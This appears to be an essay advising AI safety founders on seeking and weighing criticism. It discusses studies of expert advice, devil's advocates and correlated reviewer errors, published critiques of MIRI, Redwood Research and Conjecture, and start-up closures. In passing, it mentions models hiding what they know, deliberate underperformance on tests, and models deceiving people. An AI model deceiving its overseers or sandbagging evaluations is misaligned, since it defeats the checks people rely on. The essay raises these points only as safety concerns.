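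The advice seems to have helped. Sariri estimated the effect of an extra hour of mentoring by using clashes in the mentors' personal schedules, which presumably had nothing to do with how good the start-ups were. An extra hour increased the probability of raising more outside money than the median start-up in the same field by 3 per cent, and the probability of still being in business four years later by 1 per cent. The hours included practical help as well as criticism, so we can't tell how much the criticism contributed.

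### Whom to ask, and what to write down

Left to themselves, founders will probably choose reviewers who think like them. *Entrepreneurs' Evaluations of Mentors* reports an experiment in which 140 entrepreneurs made 2,240 assessments of potential mentors. The entrepreneurs were more likely to choose a mentor whose business values seemed close to their own, especially if the mentor had more experience.

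If the non-profit asks eight people for criticism, at least two should be people who reject its whole approach. One could be a campaigner who thinks capability tests give companies an excuse to release models. Another could come from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes safety and ethics as two largely parallel tracks of research, so an ethics researcher is likely to have read different things. At least one of the eight should have watched a company decide whether to release a model.

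The founders should then record each answer and what they did about it. An invented record for the first four replies might look like this:

| Reviewer | Chance of a changed decision | Main objection | What the founders changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former release manager | 2% | Results will arrive too late to move the launch | Will ask for access two months earlier |
| Biologist who tests models | 20% | A model could hide what it knows | Added a check for deliberate underperformance |
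| Government official | 10% | Nobody has the power to order a delay | Nothing, because the plan already marks this assumption |
| Opponent of capability tests | 4% | Companies will advertise a pass as proof of safety | Dropped the idea of a certificate |

The reviewers' average is 9 per cent, close to the 12 per cent implied by the founders' first three figures. But the only reviewer who has seen release decisions gave 2 per cent, so the founders should ring her before doing anything else.

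The last column matters most. If "nothing" appears there eight times, the founders were probably looking for approval. They should also keep a copy of the original plan, because people can easily come to believe that they had always meant to ask for early access.

### What studies of expert advice have found

Experts can sometimes judge a plan from a short document. The best evidence comes from the Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a free programme for people with early business ideas. When somebody joined, the staff wrote a standard summary of the idea and sent it to all the active mentors, who were mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor decided, without meeting the founders, whether to offer to work with them. The founders never learnt how many mentors volunteered, so an idea's popularity with mentors couldn't help it succeed by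 encouraging its founders.

*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) analysed 537 ventures and the judgements of 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer websites and apps, or business software.

Even where mentors' interest predicted success, the effect was modest. The study's working paper, *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015), covered a larger set of 652 ventures, about 22 per cent of which reached regular sales. An idea that drew mentor interest one standard deviation above average had about a 26 per cent chance of doing so, 3.8 percentage points higher than average. That difference is too small to justify a founder giving up a job or a plan.

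Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. This doesn't show that industry experience is useless, because few mentors had it. Scott and colleagues suggest that the prediction works because it combines the judgements of a large and varied group. There were more than 100 active mentors on average, so a founder who emails eight people can't expect equally accurate predictions.

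It is also unclear which of these sectors an AI safety organisation resembles. Tamper-proof boxes for AI chips are hardware, so experts could perhaps judge a plan to make them, but a fellowship or a treaty campaign isn't much like anything in the data. Success in the study meant regular sales, so the experts were predicting a form of adoption rather than effectiveness.

Good advice is also wasted if founders ignore it. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) surveyed independent inventors whose evaluators had advised them to stop, advice that the paper calls highly diagnostic. Afterwards, 29 per cent still spent money on their invention and 51 per cent spent time on it. Optimists spent 166 per cent more than pessimists, and people who had already spent a lot went on to spend more, but confidence in their own judgement made no difference. Adomdza's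 earlier thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (2004), found that among inventors who had consulted a Canadian agency, those who had put in more time were more likely to discount its advice.

Some of the inventors who spent only time may sensibly have been checking whether the experts were right. But the pattern is a good reason for founders to ask for criticism in the first month, when they have less to lose by agreeing with it, instead of the twelfth. Founders can also write a stop rule for advice before they open the replies. The non-profit's rule might be to stop if three of its eight reviewers independently name the same fatal objection and the founders can't answer it within two weeks.

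### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Founders who can't find a critic often ask a co-founder to play devil's advocate. She raises objections for ten minutes, everyone answers them, and the team leaves feeling that it has looked at both sides.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments on whether this works, and describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer and had to agree on compensation. Everybody privately favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters controlled the messages, so that in some groups everyone else appeared to agree with the participant, and in others one person appeared to argue for a much larger sum. This dissenter always made the same arguments, but some participants believed the dissenter meant them, and others believed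 the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

People who faced a real dissenter afterwards wrote down more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held. A team that appoints a devil's advocate may therefore become more certain of its existing view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, who was working for the experimenters, typed comments from a script. In one condition she was a real dissenter. In the other three she had been asked to play devil's advocate, and the other members either didn't know her own view, knew she disagreed with what she argued, or knew she agreed with it. Participants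 then listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the real dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate did better than the others, so a dissenter was less effective when the group knew she had been asked to dissent, even if they also knew she believed what she argued.

The first experiment measured people's thoughts, and the second measured the number and quality of their solutions. Neither measured whether a group's final decision was good, so they don't show that real dissenters lead to better decisions. Nemeth had also doubted devil's advocates for years before she tested them. But Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar when they put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's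 advocate.

Some evidence does support using a devil's advocate. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer to plan but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose a rival plan. Founders want better assumptions, but the study compared only two kinds of staged disagreement, so we can't tell from it how either compares with real disagreement.

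A friend who likes the plan and lists its faults because the founders asked her to is in much the same position as a devil's advocate. Her list may still contain something useful, but the founders can dismiss it more easily than criticism from somebody who thinks they are wasting three years. When they find such a critic, they should ask her what she thinks. They should avoid asking her to "make the case against us", because that has her play a role when she already disagrees with them.

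If founders can't find an expert who disagrees with them, they can write a serious memo against their own theory of change. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth describes investors who have already decided which stock to buy and then spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong. The writer has to defend the memo under questioning. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". That is her opinion, since her experiments didn't test such memos, but several days of work at least forces the writer to look for evidence.

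### What experts in AI safety know

AI safety experts can often tell a founder who tried the same idea in 2022, why developers refused it, and which result didn't hold up when somebody repeated it. A founder should give these reports a lot of weight. Experts have less evidence for judging whether the whole approach will reduce the risk. An experienced doctor has seen thousands of patients recover or die, but no AI safety expert has seen a plan prevent a catastrophe or fail to prevent one, and experts disagree about which approaches will work.

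McLean's interviews show how much experts disagreed between March 2023 and February 2024. When he asked which research would reduce the risk most, the most popular answer was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing internally. Six people chose it and two spoke against it. Evan Hubinger thought it essential because nothing else could rule out that a model was deceiving people. Ajeya Cotra thought researchers had "no traction" on interpretability. She wanted more effort to go into testing models from the outside, which she thought could supply perhaps 85 per cent of what was needed. Both had thought about the question for years, but a founder with an interpretability start-up who consulted only one of them would have received advice that depended mainly on which one they chose. Google DeepMind's later disappointment with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability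 method, didn't settle the argument, but it showed that the most popular choice was risky.

They also disagreed about the past. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on theoretical argument, eight thought it too insular, and four thought its members did too little independent thinking. The true numbers may be higher, because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean also warns that the sample wasn't representative. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, which several interviewees criticised.

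A few respondents rejected the exercise and thought the field already spent too much time on theories of impact. Richard Ngo favoured good basic science. When asked for its theory of change, he replied, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to". He argued that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict. A reviewer like him may leave most of the form blank without objecting to the founders' plan.

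Forecasts of AI progress are one of the few kinds of expert judgement that anybody can check. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If the median forecast is too low, more than half of the experts are wrong in the same direction, and asking more of them won't correct the error. A reviewer who expects slow progress will be too kind to a plan for a fellowship that takes six years to produce senior researchers, and too harsh on a project that is useful only if powerful AI arrives soon.

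Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives reasons to expect people in the field to make the same mistakes. Researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, and many are friends or partners. They often publish on their own forums instead of in journals, where strangers would review the work. David Krueger, an AI professor, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for this, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". The article concedes that this closeness is efficient, because people can message someone they know without vetting them first.

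The article isn't fully independent of the field either. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the funders the article discusses. Two of the people it quotes, Krueger and Adam Gleave, were also among McLean's 17 interviewees, and Gleave founded FAR.AI, the research group that published McLean's interviews. A founder who cited both sources as separate evidence of insularity would be counting some of the same people twice.

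Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives a possible example of such a shared mistake. He complains that the field assumes, without examination, that any sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a struggle to survive. He may be wrong, but if he is right and the non-profit's plan makes the same assumption, ten reviewers from the field could read the plan carefully and all miss the mistake.

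### Why ten experts can count for fewer than two

Suppose each reviewer's probability estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so the average of ten estimates will typically be off by only about 6 points. But averaging doesn't remove any error that comes from something the reviewers share, such as an essay they all read or a colleague they all trust.

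If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, then n opinions carry the information of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally accurate. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.6, it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Their average will typically be 16 points off, which isn't much better than asking one of them.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
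|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Three people who think fairly differently (a correlation of 0.2) are therefore worth more than a hundred who think alike.

An outsider helps even more once the founders have asked the insiders. Suppose they have asked ten insiders and add an outsider who is just as accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. To get the most accurate estimate, the founders should give her answer 39 per cent of the weight, rather than the 9 per cent it would have in a simple average. The typical error would then fall from 16 points to 12.5. Adding ninety more insiders instead would reduce it only to 15.5. If the outsider knew less and her errors had twice the variance, her answer should still get 24 per cent of the weight.

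The 0.6 is only an illustration. Measuring the real correlation would require many plans with known outcomes, which AI safety doesn't have. But a founder can look for signs that reviewers' opinions are correlated. If seven reviewers give the same reason in nearly the same words, the reason may be good, or they may all have heard it from one person. Asking them where they got it often settles this. If five of the seven say they got it from a sixth reviewer, the founder should talk to that reviewer.

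Agreement among experts can still be useful evidence. If people who normally disagree all say that a plan will fail, and give different reasons, the founders have several nearly independent opinions against it.

### Advisers who also decide on money

Founders should avoid asking for advice and a grant in the same conversation. If the reviewer might fund them, founders have a reason to hide their weakest assumption, which is the one they most need to discuss. The reviewer may also be vague, to avoid promising anything or because they would rather say "not a fit for us at the moment" than argue about whether the idea makes sense.

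Of the two programmes described earlier, MIT's kept mentors' first reactions secret and didn't use them to decide funding. At Creative Destruction Lab, the mentors are investors, and any start-up that no mentor chooses to support has to leave. Founders there may well accept advice because they need the mentors' support. Sariri's results suggest that this doesn't do much harm when the outcome is money raised, since investors know a lot about raising money. But in AI safety, a founder can please a funder without reducing any risk.

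Rejections are hard to interpret, because a funder may say no for lack of money or staff. A single acceptance can also be misleading. If each of ten funders has a 10 per cent chance of backing a bad plan, and they decide independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will back it. The founders will remember the acceptance more than the refusals, and won't mention the refusals when they announce the funding.

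Separating advisers from funders is difficult when a few funders pay for so much of the field. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. An adviser whose salary comes from the same funder may hesitate to say that the funder's favourite approach is useless. Founders can note who pays each reviewer and include some who have never applied to that funder. Funders' opinions are still worth seeking, since they have read more plans than anyone else. The best time to ask for their frank views is after they have made their funding decision, when neither side has anything left to negotiate.

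### How far to defer

There is a good case for deferring to experts. A founder who entered the field last year can't work through a decade of arguments in a month, and most new ideas have an older version that failed, often for reasons that someone in the field remembers. If the founder disagrees with eight experienced people, the most likely explanation is that the founder has missed something. Working everything out from first principles also takes time that could go into the project.

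The argument against borrowing experts' opinions is that they lack "the detailed content that generated the opinions", as a writer called Tsvi puts it in a passage Brinkman quotes in a forum comment. Without that content, Tsvi argues, the opinions can't guide action well or be updated properly on new evidence. Suppose the former release manager tells the non-profit that its test has a 2 per cent chance of changing a decision because the results will arrive too late. If a government then starts requiring access to models 60 days before release, founders who remember her reason will see that the estimate should rise, but founders who remember only the number won't know what to do with it.

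Brinkman adds that people who always defer never become experts themselves. He runs courses on AI safety strategy, so he has an interest in saying so, but the correlation formula supports a related point, that each person who adopts somebody else's view makes the field's agreement look stronger without adding information. Ole Jorgensen, another of McLean's respondents, thought that many in the field were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". It may be hard to train people out of deferring. According to Brinkman, MATS tried a strategy curriculum, but its fellows apparently wanted to get on with the research they had come to do.

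A reasonable compromise is to defer to an expert on what she has seen but argue about what she concludes from it. The non-profit's founders should believe the release manager about when companies fix their launch dates. But they can judge for themselves whether that makes the test hopeless, since she may not have considered asking for access two months earlier.

Founders can also check how well they understand an expert reviewer. Before they show her the revised plan, they should write down what they expect her to object to and how likely they expect her to think the plan is to succeed. If they are roughly right, they understand how she thinks and can use that in later decisions without emailing her. If she raises an objection they hadn't thought of, they should keep asking her questions. If they still want to go ahead against the advice of most of their reviewers, they should be able to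 name something they know that the reviewers don't.

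## Published criticism of AI safety organisations

Some critics of AI safety organisations have published their objections so that donors, job applicants and other researchers can read and discuss them. When founders email experts for criticism, only the founders see the replies. The organisations have usually answered these published objections, and several later changed their approach.

Young organisations often change course without being criticised, so criticism may not be the cause of a change that follows it. Suppose 60 per cent would change strategy within two years without criticism, and a public critique raises that to 75 per cent. Then only 15 of every 75 organisations that change after a critique, or one in five, do so because of it. To tell which ones, we would have to know what each organisation was already planning.

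### The Singularity Institute and GiveWell

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that somebody might build a machine far more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. It expected such a machine to pursue its goals so effectively that nobody could stop it, and almost any goals to be fatal to humanity unless the designers took great care. The institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness", meaning goals reasonably in line with what people want, so that it or somebody else could build a safe machine before anybody built a dangerous one.

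In May 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend the institute to donors. He knew the institute well for an outsider. GiveWell (2010) had called it a weak opportunity for donors while promising to learn more, and Karnofsky (2011) had interviewed its staff. He had also debated its ideas at length with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters, and GiveWell (2011) published the exchange. But he used only public information in the critique, so readers could check it.

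Readers could also see Karnofsky's own interests. GiveWell recommended other charities to the same sort of donor and planned to look into extinction risks itself. He suggested that donors who cared about those risks set their money aside and wait. He also said that if the replies changed his mind, he would probably try to raise money for the institute.

He attacked three assumptions in its theory of change:

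- A theory could make the machine safe without experiments. Even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the argument, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail without feedback.
- The machine would be an agent that acts on its own conclusions. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car.
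- Friendliness would still be a useful idea by the time anyone could build such a machine. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that it would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

On these figures, the theory had less than a 10 per cent chance of being relevant and, if relevant, less than a 10 per cent chance of preventing disaster, so its overall chance of preventing disaster was less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky also expected that the work, if it had any effect, would increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents. Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when so much was at stake. He rejected this argument and pointed out that the institute's most prominent people also rejected it.

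He was just as critical of the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, equal to 22 per cent of that year's budget. He thought its targets were trivial, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He wanted it to seek tests it could fail, such as trying to win over impressive people who didn't already agree with it, or inventing something harmless that would sell.

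Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the post and largely accepted its criticism. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered clearly in writing. In a comment under the post, he said the institute was already making comprehensive changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, also replied. He had argued in an earlier essay that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think.

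Because all this was public, readers can compare it with what happened. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but companies then turned them into agents that write code and run experiments. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, but thought that anyone so reckless would ignore a theory of Friendliness anyway.

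The institute changed after 2012, but the critique itself contains evidence that the change had begun earlier. Karnofsky praised the new leadership and mentioned a strategic plan and monthly updates that the institute had already published. By the time of Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser was running small pilots to see which kinds of outreach and research worked, and Yudkowsky was about to write up open problems in Friendly AI. These steps fit Karnofsky's request for more work on the institute's stated goal and more feedback, but a competent new director might have taken them anyway.

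MIRI's later changes are even harder to credit to Karnofsky. In 2020 MIRI said its newer research had fallen short, and in 2024 it turned to policy and communication. Karnofsky had predicted that MIRI's theory would probably end up irrelevant, but the research that disappointed MIRI in 2020 was a later programme, and eight years of progress in AI had given it other reasons to reconsider. MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its work by default, which left outside critics little to examine, so its own leaders had to notice the failure and report it.

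Karnofsky's views also changed. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was about how to treat tiny chances of enormous benefits. By 2016 he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of AI safety. A public exchange can change the critic's views, but nobody has shown that this one changed Karnofsky's.

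### Omega on Redwood Research

In 2023 an anonymous group called Omega began publishing critiques of AI safety organisations that had received a lot of money and little outside evaluation. Its two main authors were a technical researcher with more than four years' experience in the field and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. Readers couldn't verify this, or check whether either author had applied for a job at one of the organisations it criticised or worked for a competitor.

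Omega started with Redwood Research, the non-profit that had tried to build the classifier for descriptions of injury. Redwood had received about $21 million since 2021, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. Omega suspected that these ties made it harder for the funder to judge Redwood impartially.

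The main assumption Omega criticised was that a talented team with little machine-learning research experience could take on very ambitious projects while growing quickly. Redwood had changed direction twice, losing staff each time, and Omega thought it had produced too little for the money. Omega advised Redwood to hire senior researchers and publish more of its work for people outside AI safety.

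Omega called the classifier's failure unsurprising, since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to solve similar problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that almost any ambitious project looks obviously doomed once it has failed. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, said that the team had read the literature and consulted experts before starting. Omega then clarified that it did not object to the choice of problem, but thought Redwood should have brought a new idea to the problem or given up sooner.

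The comments also improved the critique. Omega had written that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of CHAI, an academic lab at Berkeley, without doing 3.5 times as much. But about a third of Redwood's money paid for office space for other organisations. Without that third, Redwood had roughly $6.6 million a year to CHAI's $3 million, or 2.2 times as much. After Thomas pointed this out, Omega edited its post to make the split clearer. Some of Omega's contributors thought more highly of Redwood's technical chief after Steinhardt vouched for him.

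Thomas agreed with much of the criticism. He called growing too quickly Redwood's most important error and regretted its effect on people who worked there. Karnofsky and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had warned him about this several times in private. He had gone ahead because he feared that waiting for a clearer plan would slow learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute.

So Redwood's best-placed private advisers had given it the right advice, which it hadn't followed. Omega can't take much credit for changing Thomas's mind either, because he adapted his reply from notes he had made over the previous few months and thought Redwood had already improved. The failed projects and lost staff had probably done more to persuade him. Omega also hadn't suggested AI control, the work Redwood later became known for, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they try to.

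### Omega on Conjecture

Omega's *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) described Conjecture, the company that had hosted Refine, as a for-profit start-up with about $10 million from investors and at least 22 employees after little more than a year. Omega disputed the assumption that hiring more people would improve Conjecture's research, arguing that a company should stay small until it has found something that works, because a large team has more pet projects to defend and is harder to redirect. Omega also doubted that Conjecture could satisfy investors without helping to speed up AI development.

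Omega recommended that Conjecture stop hiring junior staff, that funders not support it until it had addressed the main concerns, and that most job applicants go elsewhere. It also accused Conjecture and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, of misrepresenting themselves to funders and officials. Omega gave no details because its sources had asked for confidentiality. It admitted that this made the accusation hard to answer, and readers could do little to check it.

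Conjecture called Omega's document "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and refused to answer it line by line. It objected that Omega was criticising strategies Conjecture had since abandoned, and offered to debate anyone in public. It agreed that its research output had been weak, but pointed out that it had already written this.

Conjecture and Omega also disagreed about where the information came from. Conjecture said most of it came from confidential discussions with about 15 people advising a funder on grants. Omega replied that more than 90 per cent of it rested on public information and its own impressions. If a named critic had given this reply, readers could at least have checked whether that person had taken part in the discussions.

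Omega removed a reference to one conversation and some details of Conjecture's growth plans, softened the section on Leahy, and listed its edits at the end. Readers can therefore trace changes in the critique to the argument over it, but the record does not show the same for changes at Conjecture. Conjecture had moved to a new research direction in late 2022, months before Omega published, and had already struggled to raise money from the funders Omega was addressing.

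Some of the best objections to Omega's criticism of Conjecture came from a reader with no stake in the company. He pointed out that Conjecture was making many quick attempts in the hope that one would succeed, and that such a group will have little to show until one does. This was a fair objection, because a run of failures is weak evidence against a group when each attempt was unlikely to succeed, as with Resolution's portfolio of bets. Another commenter replied that funders still need some reason to expect a success, and that calling a strategy high-risk doesn't give them one. Critics of such a group can learn more from how it tests its ideas than from how many have worked. Omega had partly addressed Conjecture's testing when it complained that the company's posts stated bold conclusions without making clear how much evidence supported them.

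### AI Safety Camp and the missing person-weeks

AI Safety Camp faced public criticism when it lost its funding and its organisers asked for donations. The organisers could point to an assessment of the camp's impact by Arb Research, but a commenter objected that the assessment was not independent because the camp had commissioned it.

Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, agreed that this was a valid concern. He said Arb had chosen a main evaluator with no connection to the camp, though another person at Arb had taken part in early editions. He recommended taking the report "with a grain of salt" and checking its premises. A commissioned evaluator can see more than an outsider but has a reason to be lenient, so founders who hire one should agree in advance to publish the result whatever it is.

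The commenter also tried to measure the camp's output. He compared a post by one of its teams with his own post on a related subject, which had taken nine person-weeks. He thought the camp's post was slightly worse and estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks, based on four people working half-time for twelve weeks. A member of the team, who had worked about ten hours a week, put the figure at 12 to 15. Four people working at that rate for twelve weeks would put in 480 hours, or twelve full-time weeks. The camp's post had therefore taken 1.3 to 1.7 times as much work as the commenter's, instead of 2.7 times.

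The correction was helpful, but the comparison still tested the wrong assumption, because the camp ranks learning by doing above the projects' results. The team member said the team had been beginners and had learnt a lot. A better test would be whether they were doing useful research two years later, and whether they would have been doing it without the camp.

The commenter also noted that all but two of the papers the camp listed in its appeal dated from 2021 or earlier, and that neither of those two had appeared at a top conference. Ellen replied that the camp had never aimed for prestigious publications and that many valuable ideas in AI safety first appeared outside journals. But he said he would be concerned if later editions had produced fewer papers, grants and jobs relative to the camp's size, and he invited the commenter to check.

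That is close to a stop rule, but Ellen wrote it after the results were known and left the work to a critic. The organisers already had most of the information. The list of papers suggests that at least one of the three measures may have fallen. However, research takes time to publish, so recent editions would look worse even if nothing had changed. Comparing editions at the same age, such as two years after each one ended, would remove most of that problem.

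The camp went on to run its tenth edition. One of its organisers also wrote out its theory of change in response to a complaint, which is the clearest example of a comment that caused a change. The change was small, but we know the complaint caused it because the organiser told us.

### What publishing adds and what it costs

When criticism is public, other people can correct the critic. Omega had shown Redwood a draft before publishing, but it clarified the split in Redwood's budget only after Thomas raised the point in the comments. Somebody who had done the work corrected the commenter who overestimated the camp's person-weeks. A private reviewer who made the same mistakes might never have learned of them, and the founders would have had to dispute her figures on their own. Publication also helps people who would not see a private review, such as a graduate deciding which organisation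 to join.

The permanent record can also show later critics which objections an organisation accepted and whether it acted on them. For example, Kidd replied publicly to Thomas-Walters's audit by mentioning the updated impact analysis of MATS. If that analysis is published without a comparison group, readers can ask why. Even if it has one, her audit may not be the reason, since the work had begun before he replied.

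But publishing criticism makes it harder for an organisation to admit a mistake, because donors and future employees are watching. Muehlhauser could admit that past management had been poor more easily than someone who had been in charge throughout. Criticism can also make organisations more secretive. Conjecture complained that it had discussed its strategy openly with people advising a funder, but still got a reputation for not being open. A founder who reads that may decide to share less.

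Publishing criticism can also be hard on the critics. In *Omega's Shortform*, the anonymous group Omega said it had spent many weekends on the Conjecture post and several hours that week answering comments, and that the hostile ones were upsetting. One member felt that readers would have phrased things differently if the group hadn't been anonymous. Omega also regretted not explaining why it was writing the series. A reader who strongly disagreed with both critiques still thanked Omega and offered to help with the next one. Omega had planned to write about Anthropic, but another reader later lamented that the series hadn't continued.

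Anonymity protects critics in a field where a few funders and employers control most of the jobs, but readers then know less about what the critics stand to gain. The forum post *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepts that anonymous criticism can be useful for whistleblowing, but objects to anonymous people suggesting that an organisation stop hiring and raising money until it has answered them, which anybody with a grudge could do. A reasonable compromise is to give anonymous claims weight when readers can check them, as they could with Redwood's funding, and very little when they concern somebody's character and lack details.

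Founders can get much of the benefit of published criticism, with fewer drawbacks, by publishing their theory of change with the riskiest assumptions marked. Critics can then attack a particular step, which is less personal than attacking the people involved. If the non-profit published its plan for testing dangerous capabilities, a stranger at an AI company might point out that nobody there reads outside reports in the last month before a release, and the founders could check that with two phone calls.

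Before publishing, founders should save a dated list of the changes they already intend to make. When they answer a critic, they can say which objections were new to them, which they had already accepted and which they reject. Without the list, it will be easy a year later for founders to believe they had thought of everything themselves, or for the critic to claim credit for changes that were already planned.

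## What closures and outside events have shown

Founders who have closed an organisation no longer have to reassure its donors or staff, so they can be franker about what went wrong. Two founders of AI safety start-ups have published accounts detailed enough to show which assumptions failed and roughly when a small test could have exposed them. Both also relied on assumptions that no test could have settled, because the answers depended on what AI companies would build next.

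### Coordinal: automating safety research

Ronak Mehta finished a fellowship at MATS in the autumn of 2024, left his job as a machine-learning engineer and joined Catalyze's pilot. His company, Coordinal Research, set out to build a system that would automate safety research. A researcher would ask it to repeat a published result with some change, and it would write the code, run the experiments and send back a report. Mehta expected AI to speed up research anyway, and wanted safety research to benefit early.

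Mehta and his co-founder, Jacques Thibodeau, spent much of early 2025 applying for grants for Coordinal Research. It got its first $10,000 through Manifund, but its applications to larger grant-makers failed. That spring, an investor who had turned down both founders at Catalyze put in $125,000 (Catalyze reported a slightly lower figure). More than half of it had to go on computing and contractors, and the rest would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for six months at most. The founders parted in October. Mehta started again with someone else in November, and they parted in late January 2026.

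Working alone, Mehta then tried to prove the idea on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a month, with about $30,000 of computing, he raised his system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624. The system clearly beat the benchmark's reference solution on three tasks. Some of the rise came from fixing faults in the connection to the benchmark, and Mehta left out the outliers, so not all of it reflects better research.

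In mid-February Mehta asked a friend to try the app. The friend couldn't work out how to use it, because it had too many settings and it wasn't clear how big a project to ask for. Mehta was burnt out and decided to stop unless somebody funded him. Coefficient Giving considered a budget of $1 million for a year, but said no in April because he had too little research experience. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could do what his early software for running agents did, and had a feature much like his tool for managing parallel coding sessions. Newer models also matched or beat his RE-Bench scores.

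Mehta could have tested all four of his main assumptions by the spring of 2025, at least in part. The costs below are rough guesses:

| Assumption | Cheap test | Possible from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual need: AI companies won't soon build the same thing | Give a researcher the same task with Coordinal's system and with the best general coding tool | The first working prototype | A day, repeated after each major release |
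| Usability: researchers can use it without help | Watch three researchers try, and say nothing | The first demonstration, in early 2025 | An afternoon |
| Funding: grant-makers will pay for it | Ask each one what record and results it would need to see | The first applications | An hour each |
| Team: the founders can work together for years | Build something small together, then each decide separately whether to go on | Before they set up the company | Two or three weeks |

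Mehta had reason to test usability early, because a funder who saw an early demonstration had advised him to make the interface much better. He worked on it for much of the following year but rarely showed it to anyone, because he seldom thought it was ready. He could have tested demand without an interface by taking requests by email, running the system himself and sending back the reports. The company's pitch on Manifund put the computing cost of a typical project at about $100, so ten requests would have cost about $1,000.

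In the same pitch, the founders said they were confident they could persuade larger grant-makers within three months. This prediction was almost a stop rule, since it had a date and a measurable result, but they didn't say what they would do if they were wrong.

Coordinal's founders also listed four likely causes of failure: models that were too weak, the cost of computing, sceptical researchers, and the danger of speeding up research that makes AI more capable. The cost of computing did become a problem, but the list left out a split between the founders and AI companies building the same tools. The founders had worried that models would improve too slowly, but models and the companies' own tools improved so quickly that Coordinal lost its advantage.

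Mehta thinks he should have run the benchmark six to ten months earlier, because funders can understand a score. An earlier score would probably have helped him raise money, but it wouldn't have tested whether Coordinal was needed, since a high score shows only that the system works. Newer models would still have caught up, perhaps after he had hired three people.

### AISafety.com: office work in exchange for data

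In *Retrospective*, Elverlin describes a start-up that offered to automate office work for companies, using the language model GPT-3, in exchange for data useful for alignment research. He had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't make some ordinary judgements. If a customer asks for delivery by a date the company will just miss, a sensible clerk will bend the rules if the profit is large, but GPT-3 wouldn't. Elverlin suspected that language models were generally unable to reason strategically, which would affect estimates of when they would become dangerous.

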